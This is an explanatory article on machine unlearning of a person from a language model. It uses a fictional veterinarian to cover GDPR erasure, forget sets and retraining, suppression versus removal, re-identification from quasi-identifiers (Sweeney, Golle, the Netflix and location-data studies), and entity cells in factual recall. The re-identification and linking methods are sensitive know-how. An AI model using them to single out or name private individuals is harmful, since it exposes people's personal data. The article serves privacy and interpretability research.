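# Unlearning a person who can still be identified from shared attributes

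## What it means for a model to unlearn a person

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data or facts. Much of the interest in it comes from data protection law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand, with some exceptions, that an organisation erase their personal data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, trace the idea of using unlearning to meet such demands to about 2016. Lawyers and engineers still dispute whether Article 17 applies to the trained model or only to its training data. Shrishak (2025), in *Effective implementation of data subjects' rights*, an expert report for the European Data Protection Board, says that erasure has to cover both the personal data and their influence on the model.

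Ilse Marend is a fictional veterinarian, born in 1968, who lives and works in the fictional town of Oldermark. A language model's training text includes her practice's website, some local newspaper articles and a report of her bankruptcy in 2009. She asks the developer to make the model forget her, and the developer modifies the model. The question "Who is Ilse Marend?" now brings up nothing, but then somebody asks for the name of the woman born in 1968 who works as a vet in Oldermark.

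### Inside a language model

A language model is a function that takes a piece of text and gives a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. A chatbot produces an answer by repeatedly running the function, picking a token and adding it to the text. The function contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which are set during training. At each training step, software feeds a passage into the model, compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely. Each step changes millions or billions of parameters, as Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) explains. After training, the weights stay the same until someone changes them.

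Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text using its weights, so they change with the prompt. The model computes them in a stack of layers, of which Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, has 28. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer reads that list and adds to its values.

Neurons carry out part of this computation. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) defines them as the hidden units of a model's MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. In simplified form, a neuron's activation measures how well the current list of numbers matches one fixed pattern of weights. The neuron then adds a second fixed pattern of weights to the list, in proportion to that activation.

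A few neurons appear to respond to one particular person. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, located one for Barack Obama in an early layer of Qwen2.5-7B, and the model lost most of its recall about Obama when they reversed the neuron's activation. They call such a neuron an entity cell, and it gives access to facts about the person, which is not the same as containing them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that many neurons usually have to be changed to make a model get a fact wrong.

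A company can delete Ilse's row from its customer database, but a model has no such row. Bogen and colleagues stress that nobody can cleanly pick out one training example from the weights. Shrishak gives several reasons. Researchers have a limited understanding of how a given piece of data changes the weights of a large network. Every update in training builds on all the earlier ones, so a single newspaper article affects everything the model learns later. And because the software draws its data in random order, two training runs on the same data produce different models.

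### Forget sets and retraining

The standard framework therefore starts from the training data, where a developer can still find and remove specific records. The forget set is the part of the data whose influence the developer must remove, and the retain set is everything else. The standard for perfect unlearning is the retrained reference model, which the developer trains from scratch on the retain set alone.

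Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the two usual definitions. Since training is random, they compare probability distributions over models, not single models. An unlearning procedure is exact if it produces every possible model with the same probability as retraining on the retain set would. It is approximate if the two distributions differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. One popular way to measure the difference uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible outcomes, the procedure must satisfy

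Pr[unlearned model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in S] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 11 per cent likelier under one procedure than under the other. Developers may also measure the distance in behaviour instead of weights, by comparing the answers of the two models to a range of prompts.

Retraining is the simplest form of exact unlearning, but Savelli, La Quatra and colleagues (2025) point out in *FAME* that for a large model it often costs millions of dollars and takes weeks. A cheaper exact method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training), which Shrishak calls the best-known approach of its kind. The developer divides the data into separate shards before training and confines the influence of each document to its own shard. When Ilse's request arrives, the developer retrains only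 the shards with her documents. However, Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can apply SISA to a finished model such as Llama 3 405B, a large open model from Meta.

Approximate methods adjust the weights of the finished model, typically through a short round of further training. They take far less computation, and most of the research on language models concerns them. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 180 papers in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* and concluded that producing the retrained reference model is generally infeasible at this scale. They instead set a looser goal, that the model should no longer memorise the content of the forget set and should preserve all other content. Yoon and colleagues object that a model can meet this goal merely by failing to answer. They would call a result unlearning only if the claim is that the model matches the retrained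 model or a stated substitute for it.

This framework fits a person poorly because a person such as Ilse is not a set of documents. Qiu and colleagues distinguish requests to forget particular texts from requests to forget an entity, such as an individual or a book, and they consider entity requests much harder. Developers usually turn a request about an entity into one about texts by collecting or writing samples that concern it. This leaves the scope of the request unclear. In an example from Yoon and colleagues, "forget Stephen King" could refer to his biography, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the film adaptations.

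In Ilse's case, the obvious forget set is every document that names her. An article about "the Oldermark vet who lost her practice in 2009" would then stay in the retain set, and a model retrained on that set would learn the story again, which the definition allows. Yoon and colleagues accept that a properly unlearned model should still be able to give information that survives in duplicates or paraphrases outside the forget set.

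She might not supply any documents. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Anchors to Supervision*, argue that she should not have to, because sending sensitive texts to a company creates a new leak and lets malicious users have other people's data erased. Under their scheme, she gives only her name or a short description. The system then questions the model repeatedly about her, keeps what comes up often, and writes its own forget set from the results. It also writes a neighbour set of questions about related people, whom the model should still recall. Their sample forget question gives a description and asks for a name: which artist released "Blank Space" in 2014? The answer is Taylor Swift.

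Many tests instead give the model a person's name and ask for facts about them. Savelli and colleagues built a collection of 1,000 fictional film actors and directors, each with twenty facts such as a birthplace, a birth date and an education. Researchers prefer fictional people because a real person may not have appeared in the original training data, so a model that gives no answer may never have learned one. Each of the 20,000 question-answer pairs contains the character's full name, and the model has to supply the fact. A model could fail every question and still produce the name when given a description of the character.

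### Editing and suppression

Knowledge editing, one of two related techniques often called unlearning, changes what a model asserts about something while leaving its other abilities alone. Qiu and colleagues explain that editing aims for a specific new answer, whereas unlearning need not replace what it removes. For example, an edit could make the model complete "Ilse Marend works as a" with "baker". Yoon and colleagues count this as overwriting because the influence of the old data remains.

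Suppression stops a model from stating something that its weights still hold. A developer can train the model to refuse questions about Ilse or, without changing the weights, filter out any answer that contains her name. Bogen and colleagues treat removal and suppression as different goals that need different methods. Neither guarantees the other, because suppressed information can resurface and a model can generate something close to data that its developer removed. The two are hard to tell apart from outside the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models after unlearning of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge. That result concerns hacking, not people, but it is a reason to be careful with a model that has only stopped answering questions about Ilse.

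### Names and descriptions

Statisticians faced a version of Ilse's problem long before language models, when they published records about people without the names, and their terms apply here too. A direct identifier is a detail that identifies one person by itself, such as a passport number or, usually, a full name. A quasi-identifier is an attribute that many people share but that helps to identify one of them when combined with others. Ilse's sex, birth year, town and job are all quasi-identifiers. Whether a detail is a direct identifier depends on the setting. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a direct identifier in its 2023 guidance on government datasets as one that works alone "within a specific operational context". For example, "Ilse Marend" may be unique in a whole country, while a very common name may fit thousands of people in one city.

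Singling out means narrowing a population to one person, whether or not anyone learns the name. Re-identification links a description or a nameless record to a named person. The GDPR covers both. Under Article 4, people are identifiable if somebody can identify them "directly or indirectly", by a name or by factors such as their economic or social identity. Recital 26, which Korff (2025) quotes in a handbook for data protection officers, includes singling out among the means of identification to take into account, provided that someone is reasonably likely to use them.

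According to NIST, agencies thought for decades that they only needed to remove identifying details from a dataset before releasing it, until research from the mid-1990s onwards showed that outsiders could re-identify people in the records. A model that no longer responds to Ilse's name is somewhat like such a dataset, because it may still contain other details about her.

### Where the link can lie

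A model may still be able to identify Ilse from a description after a developer removes the part that responds to her name. This task is an inverse lookup, the reverse of recalling attributes from a name. The model could get the link between the description and Ilse from facts about her in its weights, facts about other people or things in its weights, the user's prompt, or the web.

The most direct way for the model to identify Ilse is from facts about her. If it learned from many articles that the vet in Oldermark is Ilse Marend, it may get from the description to the name using weights that it doesn't use when the question includes her name. An entity cell that responds to "Ilse Marend" has nothing to respond to when the prompt contains only a town, a job and a year.

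The weights can also hold facts that reveal something about a person without naming her. Suppose the model has learned that Pieter Marend founded the Oldermark animal clinic, that his only daughter took it over, and that the daughter's name is Ilse. A forget set about Ilse might include only the last fact, but someone could still infer her surname and job from the other two. Facts from which someone can infer an erased fact are its supporting facts.

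A user's prompt can supply information that the model's weights lack. Bogen and colleagues describe a developer who retrains a model from scratch without one person's data but keeps the data of similar people. A user then enters public facts about that person, such as an address and demographic details, and the model combines them with patterns it learned from the others to reveal something about the person's health. The user in this example already knows who the person is, but a prompt can also help the model identify someone. If a user pastes in a list of Oldermark's veterinarians with their ages and asks which of them fits, the model has all it needs to name Ilse, and no change to its record of her would prevent that.

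Finally, many models can search the web. A search for vets in Oldermark may turn up the practice's own site, and the model can repeat the name it finds there. Using the search result is not parametric recall, which means answering from the weights alone, without search or supplied documents. To prevent this, a developer would have to restrict the search tool or the answer.

What would count as success for Ilse is a separate matter, and it has at least three possible meanings:

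- The model stays silent about her.
- The model matches one that never had her data in its training.
- Nobody can single her out with the model's help.

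## How shared attributes single out one person

Each detail in the description of Ilse Marend fits thousands of people, but together they may fit only her, because each one rules out most of the people who fit the others. Suppose her country has 10 million inhabitants, spread evenly over 80 birth years, and half of them are women. Oldermark has 20,000 people, one five-hundredth of the population, and one person in 2,000 is a vet.

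Information theory uses bits to measure how much an attribute narrows the set of possible people, and each bit halves that set. An attribute that a fraction p of people share provides log₂(1/p) bits. Singling out one of N people takes about log₂(N) bits, which is about 23.3 bits for a country of 10 million.

| Attribute | Share of people | Bits | Expected matches left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 1/2 | 1.0 | 5,000,000 |
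| Born in 1968 | 1/80 | 6.3 | 62,500 |
| Lives in Oldermark | 1/500 | 9.0 | 125 |
| Vet | 1/2,000 | 11.0 | 0.06 |

The bits add up to 27.3, four more than necessary. Each extra bit halves the expected number of other people who fit the description, so four extra bits reduce it from one to one-sixteenth, or about 0.06.

An expected number of 0.06 doesn't rule out a second match. To find the chance that Ilse is unique, multiply the four fractions, which gives p = 1/160,000,000 as the chance that any one other person fits. That person fails to fit with probability 1 − p, and all 9,999,999 others fail to fit with probability

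(1 − p)^(N − 1) ≈ e^(−0.0625) ≈ 0.94

So Ilse is unique with a probability of about 94 per cent. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, use the same formula, together with a second one for the chance that a match is correct:

(1 − (1 − p)^N) / (Np)

This chance is a little higher, about 97 per cent for Ilse, because someone guessing between two matching people is still right half the time.

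### Correlated and uneven attributes

Multiplying the fractions is correct only if the attributes are independent. Suppose Oldermark has a veterinary college, and vets are four times as common there as elsewhere. The town then has 40 vets instead of 10, and the expected number of other matches rises to 0.25. The chance that Ilse is unique falls to e^(−0.25), or about 78 per cent. To somebody who already knows her town, her job adds nine bits instead of eleven.

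Correlation between attributes can also make people easier to single out. *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) describes a Chicago ZIP code (a US postal area) that consisted mainly of a retirement community. Fewer than 12 of its residents were under 65, so an ordinary birth year such as 1954 was rare there. Sweeney concluded that the frequency of each attribute on its own doesn't generally show which combinations are rare.

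The same attribute also narrows the search more for some people than for others. If Ilse lived in a capital city with a tenth of the population, her town would provide 3.3 bits of information instead of 9. We would then expect about three other people to fit her description, and she would have only a 4 per cent chance of being unique.

Rules of thumb based on average bits hide these differences. In *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, Cook calculates that ZIP code, sex and full birth date together carry 29.7 bits of information. That is enough in theory to single out anyone in the United States, whose population is between 2^28 and 2^29, but Cook points out that the sum assumes independence several times. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, object that the popular claim that 33 bits are enough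 to identify anyone on Earth assumes every combination of attributes is equally common. In their model, attributes that average 40 bits could correctly identify 99 per cent of the world's population or only 45 per cent, depending on how unevenly people are spread over the combinations.

### Estimates from the census

Sweeney estimated that 87 per cent of Americans (216 million of 248 million) probably had a unique combination of ZIP code, sex and full birth date. The share fell to 53 per cent when the town replaced the ZIP code, and to 18 per cent when the county did.

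Sweeney worked from summary tables of the 1990 census, which gave the number of people in each age group in each area but not their birthdays, so she used a threshold to estimate how many were unique. For the six years from age 19 to 24, there are 365 × 6 × 2 = 4,380 combinations of birth date and sex. If a ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents in that age group, she counted all of them as probably unique. Otherwise, she counted none. This method overcounts unique people in groups just below the threshold. If 4,380 people fell at random into 4,380 combinations, only about 37 per cent of them would have a combination that no one else shared.

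Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, calculated the probability instead. Golle used 2000 census counts of people by sex, year of age and ZIP code, and assumed that births fall evenly over the year. In a group of n people who match on all three, the expected number who share their birthday with nobody else is n × (364/365)^(n − 1). For a group of 200, that is 58 per cent. Over the whole country, Golle found that 63 per cent of people were unique, and 61 per cent in the 1990 data that Sweeney had used. Golle could not explain the gap from Sweeney's result with certainty, but suspected that the 1990 ZIP code tables gave ages too coarsely. Sweeney's threshold probably also accounts for some of it. For counties, Golle's figure of 15 per cent is close to Sweeney's.

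Most of this uniqueness comes from the exact birth date. When Golle replaced the full date with the month and year, the share of unique people fell from 63 to 4 per cent, and with the year alone it was 0.2 per cent. The typical American under 50 shared a sex, ZIP code and birth year with about 200 people. Similarly, about 125 people fit Ilse's description before anyone mentions her job, which singles her out because it is unusual in a group of that size.

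### k-anonymity

Before publishing records about people, an organisation can try to make sure that nobody is alone in such a group. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers occurs in at least k records. With k = 5, someone who knows Ilse's sex, birth year, town and job is left with at least five records, one of which may be hers.

Publishers reach this point by replacing exact values with broader ones and deleting those that are still too rare. For example, they could give Ilse's decade of birth instead of the year, and a region ten times the size of Oldermark instead of the town. The expected number of other people who fit would rise from 0.06 to about six. Publishers would still have to check the records, since an average of six doesn't guarantee a group of five.

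Each added attribute splits people into smaller groups. Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible sets of answers, so 10 million people spread evenly over them would form groups of about ten. Thirty questions have more than a billion possible sets, over a hundred for each person. Real answers cluster, which slows the splitting. But with each added attribute, the publisher still has to make the data less precise to keep people from being singled out, and eventually the data loses the detail that made it worth publishing.

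Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) argue in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* that k-anonymity fails completely on records with very many attributes, such as purchases or film ratings. K-anonymity also requires the publisher to decide in advance which attributes an outsider might know, and in such records an outsider might know any of them. Even a large enough group may not protect the people in it. If all five vets in Ilse's group went bankrupt, a reader learns that she did too without finding out which record is hers.

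### Many weak clues

In 2019, Rocher and colleagues estimated how likely a person is to be unique as more of their demographic attributes are known. They used a sample to build a statistical model of how common each value is and how strongly each pair of attributes is associated. They tested the model on 210 populations drawn from census and survey data. When it was fitted to only 1 per cent of a population, about 7 per cent of the people it rated more than 95 per cent likely to be unique were not. Applied to Massachusetts, the model estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98 per cent of people unique. The paper's summary extends this figure to Americans in general, although the calculation covers only Massachusetts.

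Film ratings identify people less obviously. In 2006 Netflix published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 unnamed subscribers for a contest to improve its recommendations. Narayanan and Shmatikov measured how much an outsider needed to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. Their program compared the known ratings and dates with every record and gave more weight to films that few people had rated. It accepted the best match only if it scored much higher than the second-best.

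Eight ratings singled out 99 per cent of the records, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. Two ratings, with dates accurate to three days, singled out 68 per cent. For the other 32 per cent, the outsider had all but about three of the roughly 19 bits needed to find one record in the dataset. Being three bits short is equivalent to choosing among eight equally likely records. Hundreds of subscribers typically shared any one rating, so no single film was enough to identify a record. Narayanan and Shmatikov warn against adding up the bits for separate films, because the films' audiences overlap.

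A few places and times can also single out one person. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Verleysen and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of mobile phone records for 1.5 million people, with locations given to the nearest antenna and times to the nearest hour. Four such points were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people. Making the data coarser helped little, because uniqueness fell only with about the tenth root of the resolution. By that formula, data ten times coarser would still leave about four-fifths of the original uniqueness.

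The exact share depends on the data. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that four points singled out nearly 75 per cent of people in Shenzhen, where many used their phones less. *YJMob100K* describes a Japanese dataset that records the movements of 100,000 people on a grid of 500-metre squares, with times rounded to half an hour and the city and dates concealed. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) reports that after researchers re-identified this dataset, one known point singled out about 13 per cent of the people and two points about 97 per cent.

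### Larger populations

Some researchers and companies object that such figures are high only because the datasets are small. In a larger dataset, more people share the same points. The privacy researcher El Emam estimated that among about 20 million people, four location points would single out only 1 per cent.

Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this objection on the phone records of one million people. Uniqueness fell slowly as the sample grew. With three points, it fell from 98 per cent among 100,000 people to 93 per cent among a million. With four points, it was still 98 per cent among a million.

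They also found that El Emam's method assumes everybody is either unique or has exactly one double, and proved that this assumption always produces the lowest possible estimate. In their own data, two points singled out 86 per cent of 200,000 people. El Emam's method predicted that this would drop to 30 per cent among a million people, but the true figure was about 70 per cent.

For populations larger than their dataset, Farzanehfar and colleagues relied on a model of how people move and use their phones. With it, they estimated that 93 per cent of people in a population of 60 million would be unique given four known points. But when they varied the model's assumptions for 20 million people, the four-point estimates ranged from 43 to 100 per cent. They also calculated a minimum without this model. They proved that uniqueness falls more and more slowly as the population grows, so it can never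 drop below a straight line that continues the curve's current slope. For 60 million people, this minimum is 22 per cent with four points and 87 per cent with five. The objection is therefore correct that population size matters, but in location data it matters far less than El Emam's estimate implied.

With other kinds of information, accuracy can fall sharply as the population grows. In a 2025 paper, Rocher and colleagues forecast this drop from small experiments. They measure correctness, the share of people a technique identifies correctly. If four people share all the known attributes, each counts as a quarter of a correct match. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, one for the average information in bits and one for how unevenly people are spread over combinations of attributes. If a technique is right for 99 per cent of people in a group of 100 and 80 per cent in a group of 1,000,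 the formula predicts 21 per cent in a group of 10,000.

They checked the formula against 476 curves from real and artificial data. Their forecasts for populations ten times larger than those they had measured were typically off by about 5 percentage points for exact attributes such as birth dates and 10 points for machine-learning techniques. Recognising authors by their writing style worked well in small groups but deteriorated quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people. Face recognition declined so slowly that they forecast it would correctly identify 62 per cent of people from one photograph each, with everyone on Earth as candidates. An experiment that finds Ilse among 100 candidates is therefore little evidence of whether she could be found among 10 million, unless it also shows how accuracy changes with the number of candidates.

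### From unique to identified

To re-identify the person behind a unique record with no name, somebody also needs a source that lists the same attributes next to names. Sweeney bought the list of registered voters in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. It gave each voter's name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex. She used ZIP code, birth date and sex to find the medical record of William Weld, then the state's governor, in hospital data that had no names.

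Critics of such work point out that a match can be wrong. Published data usually cover only part of a population, so the one record that fits may belong to somebody else if the right person's record is missing. They argue that this gives everyone plausible deniability. Rocher and colleagues answered in their 2019 paper by calculating the probability that a particular match is right. Using those three attributes alone, they put the chance that Weld was unique at 58 per cent and the chance that Sweeney had the right record at 77 per cent, so the critics had a point about that match. If the hospital data had also recorded that Weld had five children, the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8 per cent. The more attributes an outsider knows, the less doubt incomplete data leave about a match.

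The records used for linking may also be incomplete. Sweeney and her team later examined 1,130 profiles from the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers publish their DNA and health information. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports that about 579 of the volunteers had stated their ZIP code, birth date and sex, and that the team named 241 of them, or 42 per cent, using voter lists and other public records. The project confirmed that 97 per cent of the names were right, allowing for nicknames. *How unique am I?*, from Sweeney's own Data Privacy Lab, gives a range of 84 to 97 per cent. The share of people named was well below the share who would be unique by Golle's estimate (63 per cent) or Sweeney's (87 per cent).

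The gap was wider in the Netflix study. Narayanan and Shmatikov tried to link Netflix records to the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people post ratings publicly, often under their own names. IMDb restricts automated copying, so they tested only a few dozen users and matched two of them to Netflix records. Both matches were exceptionally strong, with the best record 28 standard deviations ahead of the second-best in one case and 15 in the other, but the researchers had no way to confirm them. They called the result a proof of concept and said it did not show what share of IMDb users someone could find this way. The 99 per cent figure applies to an outsider who already knows eight of a subscriber's ratings.

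The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices*, a response to the genome study, calls Sweeney's work important but does not accept that it discredits removing identifying details. Some researchers try to estimate how often an actual attack would succeed instead of what share of people are unique. *Measuring re-identification risk using a synthetic estimator to enable data sharing* does this by generating an artificial population that resembles the data, drawing a sample from it, and calculating how often an attacker would match a sampled record to the right person.

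Such success rates apply to one attacker with particular sources, and a new source can raise them later. An average can also hide the people at greatest risk. Rocher and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that a technique that is right for only 5 per cent of people still identifies some of them. Uniqueness is therefore best read as the number of people an attacker could name with a complete list of the population and its attributes, and it also measures singling out directly.

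The website of Ilse's practice would serve as a linking source. The older attacks needed such information in structured tables, but *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) found that language models can now match people from ordinary text. A model trained on the website may not need a separate source.

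## Where a language model keeps what it knows about a person

Suppose a model's training text included the website of Ilse Marend's veterinary practice, and a user types "Ilse Marend works as a". To complete the sentence, the model has to get from a few tokens of her name to the token "vet". Researchers call this factual recall and have studied it mostly with famous people and short sentences. They understand how a model gets from a name to a fact better than how its weights store the fact.

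### From a name to a fact

Besides MLP neurons, every layer has attention heads, which copy information only from earlier tokens to later ones. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the usual account of factual recall, which has three stages.

The model first combines the tokens that make up the name. Its vocabulary might split "Ilse Marend" into "Il", "se", "Mar" and "end", none of which identifies her on its own. Attention heads in the early layers gather information from the first three tokens onto the fourth, so that the list of numbers at "end" represents the full name.

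Next, MLP neurons in the early and middle layers add attributes to that list, such as a job and a town. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) describe this in *Summing Up The Facts* as looking up all the known facts at once, because the list at the name can't depend on the words that follow it. The attributes could therefore include Ilse's bankruptcy even if the user asks only about her job.

Finally, attention heads in later layers copy the requested attribute from "end" to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts "vet". The stages can overlap. When the question follows the name, as it does here, deeper layers may also add facts at the words "works as a", using both the name and the question.

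To find out which layers matter, Hochman and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces some of the activations in one run of a model with activations from another run. For example, the model completes the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". They froze the activations at Merkel's name after a given layer, so that later layers could add nothing to them, and looked for the earliest layer at which the model still answered "German", which was layer 9 in this example.

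They then took the same sentence about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English", and copied the activations at his name into as many of the earlier layers as possible. Layers 4 and 8 had to process Merkel's name, but the layers before and between them could hold Gates's activations without changing the answer.

Hochman and colleagues repeated this for a range of facts in two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In most cases the attribute was available by the early or middle layers, but only after several layers, often non-adjacent ones, had contributed. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers, deeper and longer than the one the model normally uses. Disabling one path to Ilse's job might therefore leave another working. The experiment is only indirect evidence of this, because the researchers swapped activations and didn't change any weights.

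### Several contributions to one answer

Chughtai and colleagues studied the last stage in Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion weights. Before a model produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Researchers can calculate how much each attention head and neuron adds to these scores. Chughtai and colleagues found that the right answer comes from several components combined, not from any single one. Each of these components raises the scores of a set of candidates, and the right answer scores highest because it belongs to more than one set.

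Some attention heads, called subject heads, draw on the person's name and raise the model's scores for that person's attributes, whatever the question is. In the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one subject head raised the score for "basketball". Relation heads draw on the question and raise the scores for many answers of the right kind. Given "has the capital city", they raise the scores for a range of cities, largely regardless of which country the prompt names. Mixed heads do both. MLP neurons at the end of the prompt also raise the scores for answers of the right kind.

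Here is an invented example for "Ilse Marend works as a", with only four candidates:

| Candidate | Added because of the name | Added because of the question | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| vet | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Oldermark | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| baker | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| teacher | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A candidate's probability is e^score divided by the sum of e^score over all the candidates. The name alone would give "vet" a probability of 44 per cent, tied with "Oldermark". The question alone would give it 32 per cent, tied with "baker" and "teacher". The name and question together give "vet" 71 per cent.

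If a developer removed the name's entire contribution, the model would still output "vet" about a third of the time. A correct answer after unlearning can therefore come from the type of question alone, so a tester needs to know how often the model would answer correctly about a stranger. If the developer removed only part of the contribution, so that one of several subject heads no longer raised the score for "vet", that score would fall, but the other heads could keep it above the score for "baker".

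Chughtai and colleagues used a small set of handwritten prompts and counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. Their preliminary results suggest that relation heads in larger models depend more on the subject, so these models may process the name and the question less separately than Pythia does.

### Entity cells

If the early layers turn a name into an identity, some neuron there might respond to one person regardless of what the prompt says about them. Yona and colleagues searched for such neurons in seven models. They call them "entity cells," after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one person, such as one's grandmother.

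The researchers chose 200 popular entities, mostly from PopQA, a set of questions based on the Wikidata database. These were 48 people, 82 places, 6 organisations and 64 other entries, mainly films and other titles. For each entity, they wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Qwen2.5-7B, the model they studied most closely, has about 530,000 of these neurons.

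Some neurons have high activations on almost any text, so Yona and colleagues first measured each neuron's mean activation μ and standard deviation σ on 399 generic prompts. They converted each activation a into a standardised value

z = (a − μ) / σ

which gives the number of standard deviations by which the activation exceeds the neuron's usual level. The stability score of a neuron for an entity is then

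S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

with both taken over the prompts about that entity. (The full formulas add a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid division by zero.) The neuron with the highest score is the candidate entity cell.

The score is higher for neurons that respond strongly and steadily. A neuron with z-values of 9 and 11 on two prompts has a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 1 and a score of 100. Values of 2 and 18 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 8, so the score is 12.5. A steady but weak neuron, with values of 0.9 and 1.1, scores 10.

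The formula doesn't compare entities, so a neuron that scores highly for Trump could respond just as strongly to other politicians. The experiments that follow are needed to tell whether it matters specifically for Trump.

A search of all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B found 99 per cent of the entities' top neurons in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were the neurons for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also everyday words. Most misspellings and variants of Obama's name led to one neuron, "FBI" and its full form to another, and "Paris" written in several scripts to a third. In a version of the model further trained to follow instructions, 190 of the 200 entities kept the same top neuron.

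### Suppressing and activating a cell

A neuron can respond to a person without affecting what the model recalls about them. To test whether the Obama neuron affects recall, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by numbers from 1 down to −3, a method they call negative ablation. Multiplying by 1 changes nothing, multiplying by 0 switches the neuron off, and multiplying by a negative number makes it add the reverse of its usual pattern.

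At −3, recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, on a scale adjusted for how the model performs with unfamiliar names. Recall about Trump, the control, fell only to 0.996. Reversing the neuron pushes the model's representation away from Obama, so the drop in recall about Obama doesn't show how much the model would forget if a developer only deleted the neuron.

Of the 200 top neurons, 131 passed automated checks, which required a substantial loss of recall about the matching entity and no general breakdown of the model. Neurons for people passed less often (26 of 48, or 54 per cent) than neurons for places (56 of 82, or 68 per cent). The neurons for Abraham Lincoln, Billy Joel and Will Smith passed, but those for George Washington, Mark Twain and Muhammad Ali did not. The 26 also include neurons for Thor, Krishna and the bare names Peter and Paul, so fewer than 26 provide evidence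 about individual people.

Yona and colleagues then tried to make the model recall facts about somebody whose name was missing from the prompt. They used two questions about each of the 131 entities, such as who the entity's spouse is. With the name in place, the model got 109 of the 262 questions right. A question counted as right if a correct answer's first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. In those 109 questions, they replaced the name with X. In the neuron's layer, they inserted the average activations for entities at X, which made X resemble an entity, but no particular one. Finally, they set the chosen neuron to a value based on its activation when the name is present.

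The model answered 69 of the 109 questions correctly (63.3 per cent) with the right neuron activated. It answered 2 correctly (1.8 per cent) with a different entity's neuron, or with only the average activations. One neuron usually worked as well as several. Of 79 entities, 41 passed with the top neuron alone and 42 with the top five.

The 63.3 per cent is somewhat optimistic because Yona and colleagues tried nine activation strengths for each entity and kept the one that worked best. The lowest strength set the neuron to its usual value for that entity, and the highest multiplied that value's distance from the average by 200. They acknowledge that a single fixed strength could give a lower result.

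Another weakness is the small number of prompts. Yona and colleagues report using two per entity, and with only two values a neuron can look stable by accident. A neuron with z-values of 3.00 and 3.01 would score about 1,800, far more than the neuron above with values of 9 and 11. The suppression test can discard such a neuron but can't recover a better one that the search missed.

The results were also much weaker in models other than Qwen2.5-7B. The next table shows how many of the 200 entities had a top neuron that passed the suppression test, and how many of those entities also passed an activation test using up to five neurons.

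| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

In OLMo-7B, suppressing an entity's neuron also reduced recall about the control entity. Even Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5-7B, gave noisier results. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may partly explain this. The method could also miss entities that a model represents with several neurons, because it ranks neurons one at a time.

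Some cells respond to more than one entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, Troy and Helen of Troy have the same top neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the method reads activations at the end of the name, so the neuron may respond partly to that word. However, the results for misspellings and other scripts show that the exact spelling is not essential. A cell for Ilse Marend might also respond to her father, Pieter Marend.

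The model might also have no cell for her. The study covered only popular entities, and a local vet appears in far less text than Barack Obama or Billy Joel.

### Access without storage

In the activation experiment, X replaces the name, so the prompt contains no information about who X is. The neuron adds the same fixed pattern whether the question is about a spouse or a birthplace, and later layers turn that pattern into the right answer. The pattern might carry a few attributes, but most of what the answer requires is probably stored downstream of the neuron. This is why Yona and colleagues describe the cells as points of access to facts that the model stores elsewhere.

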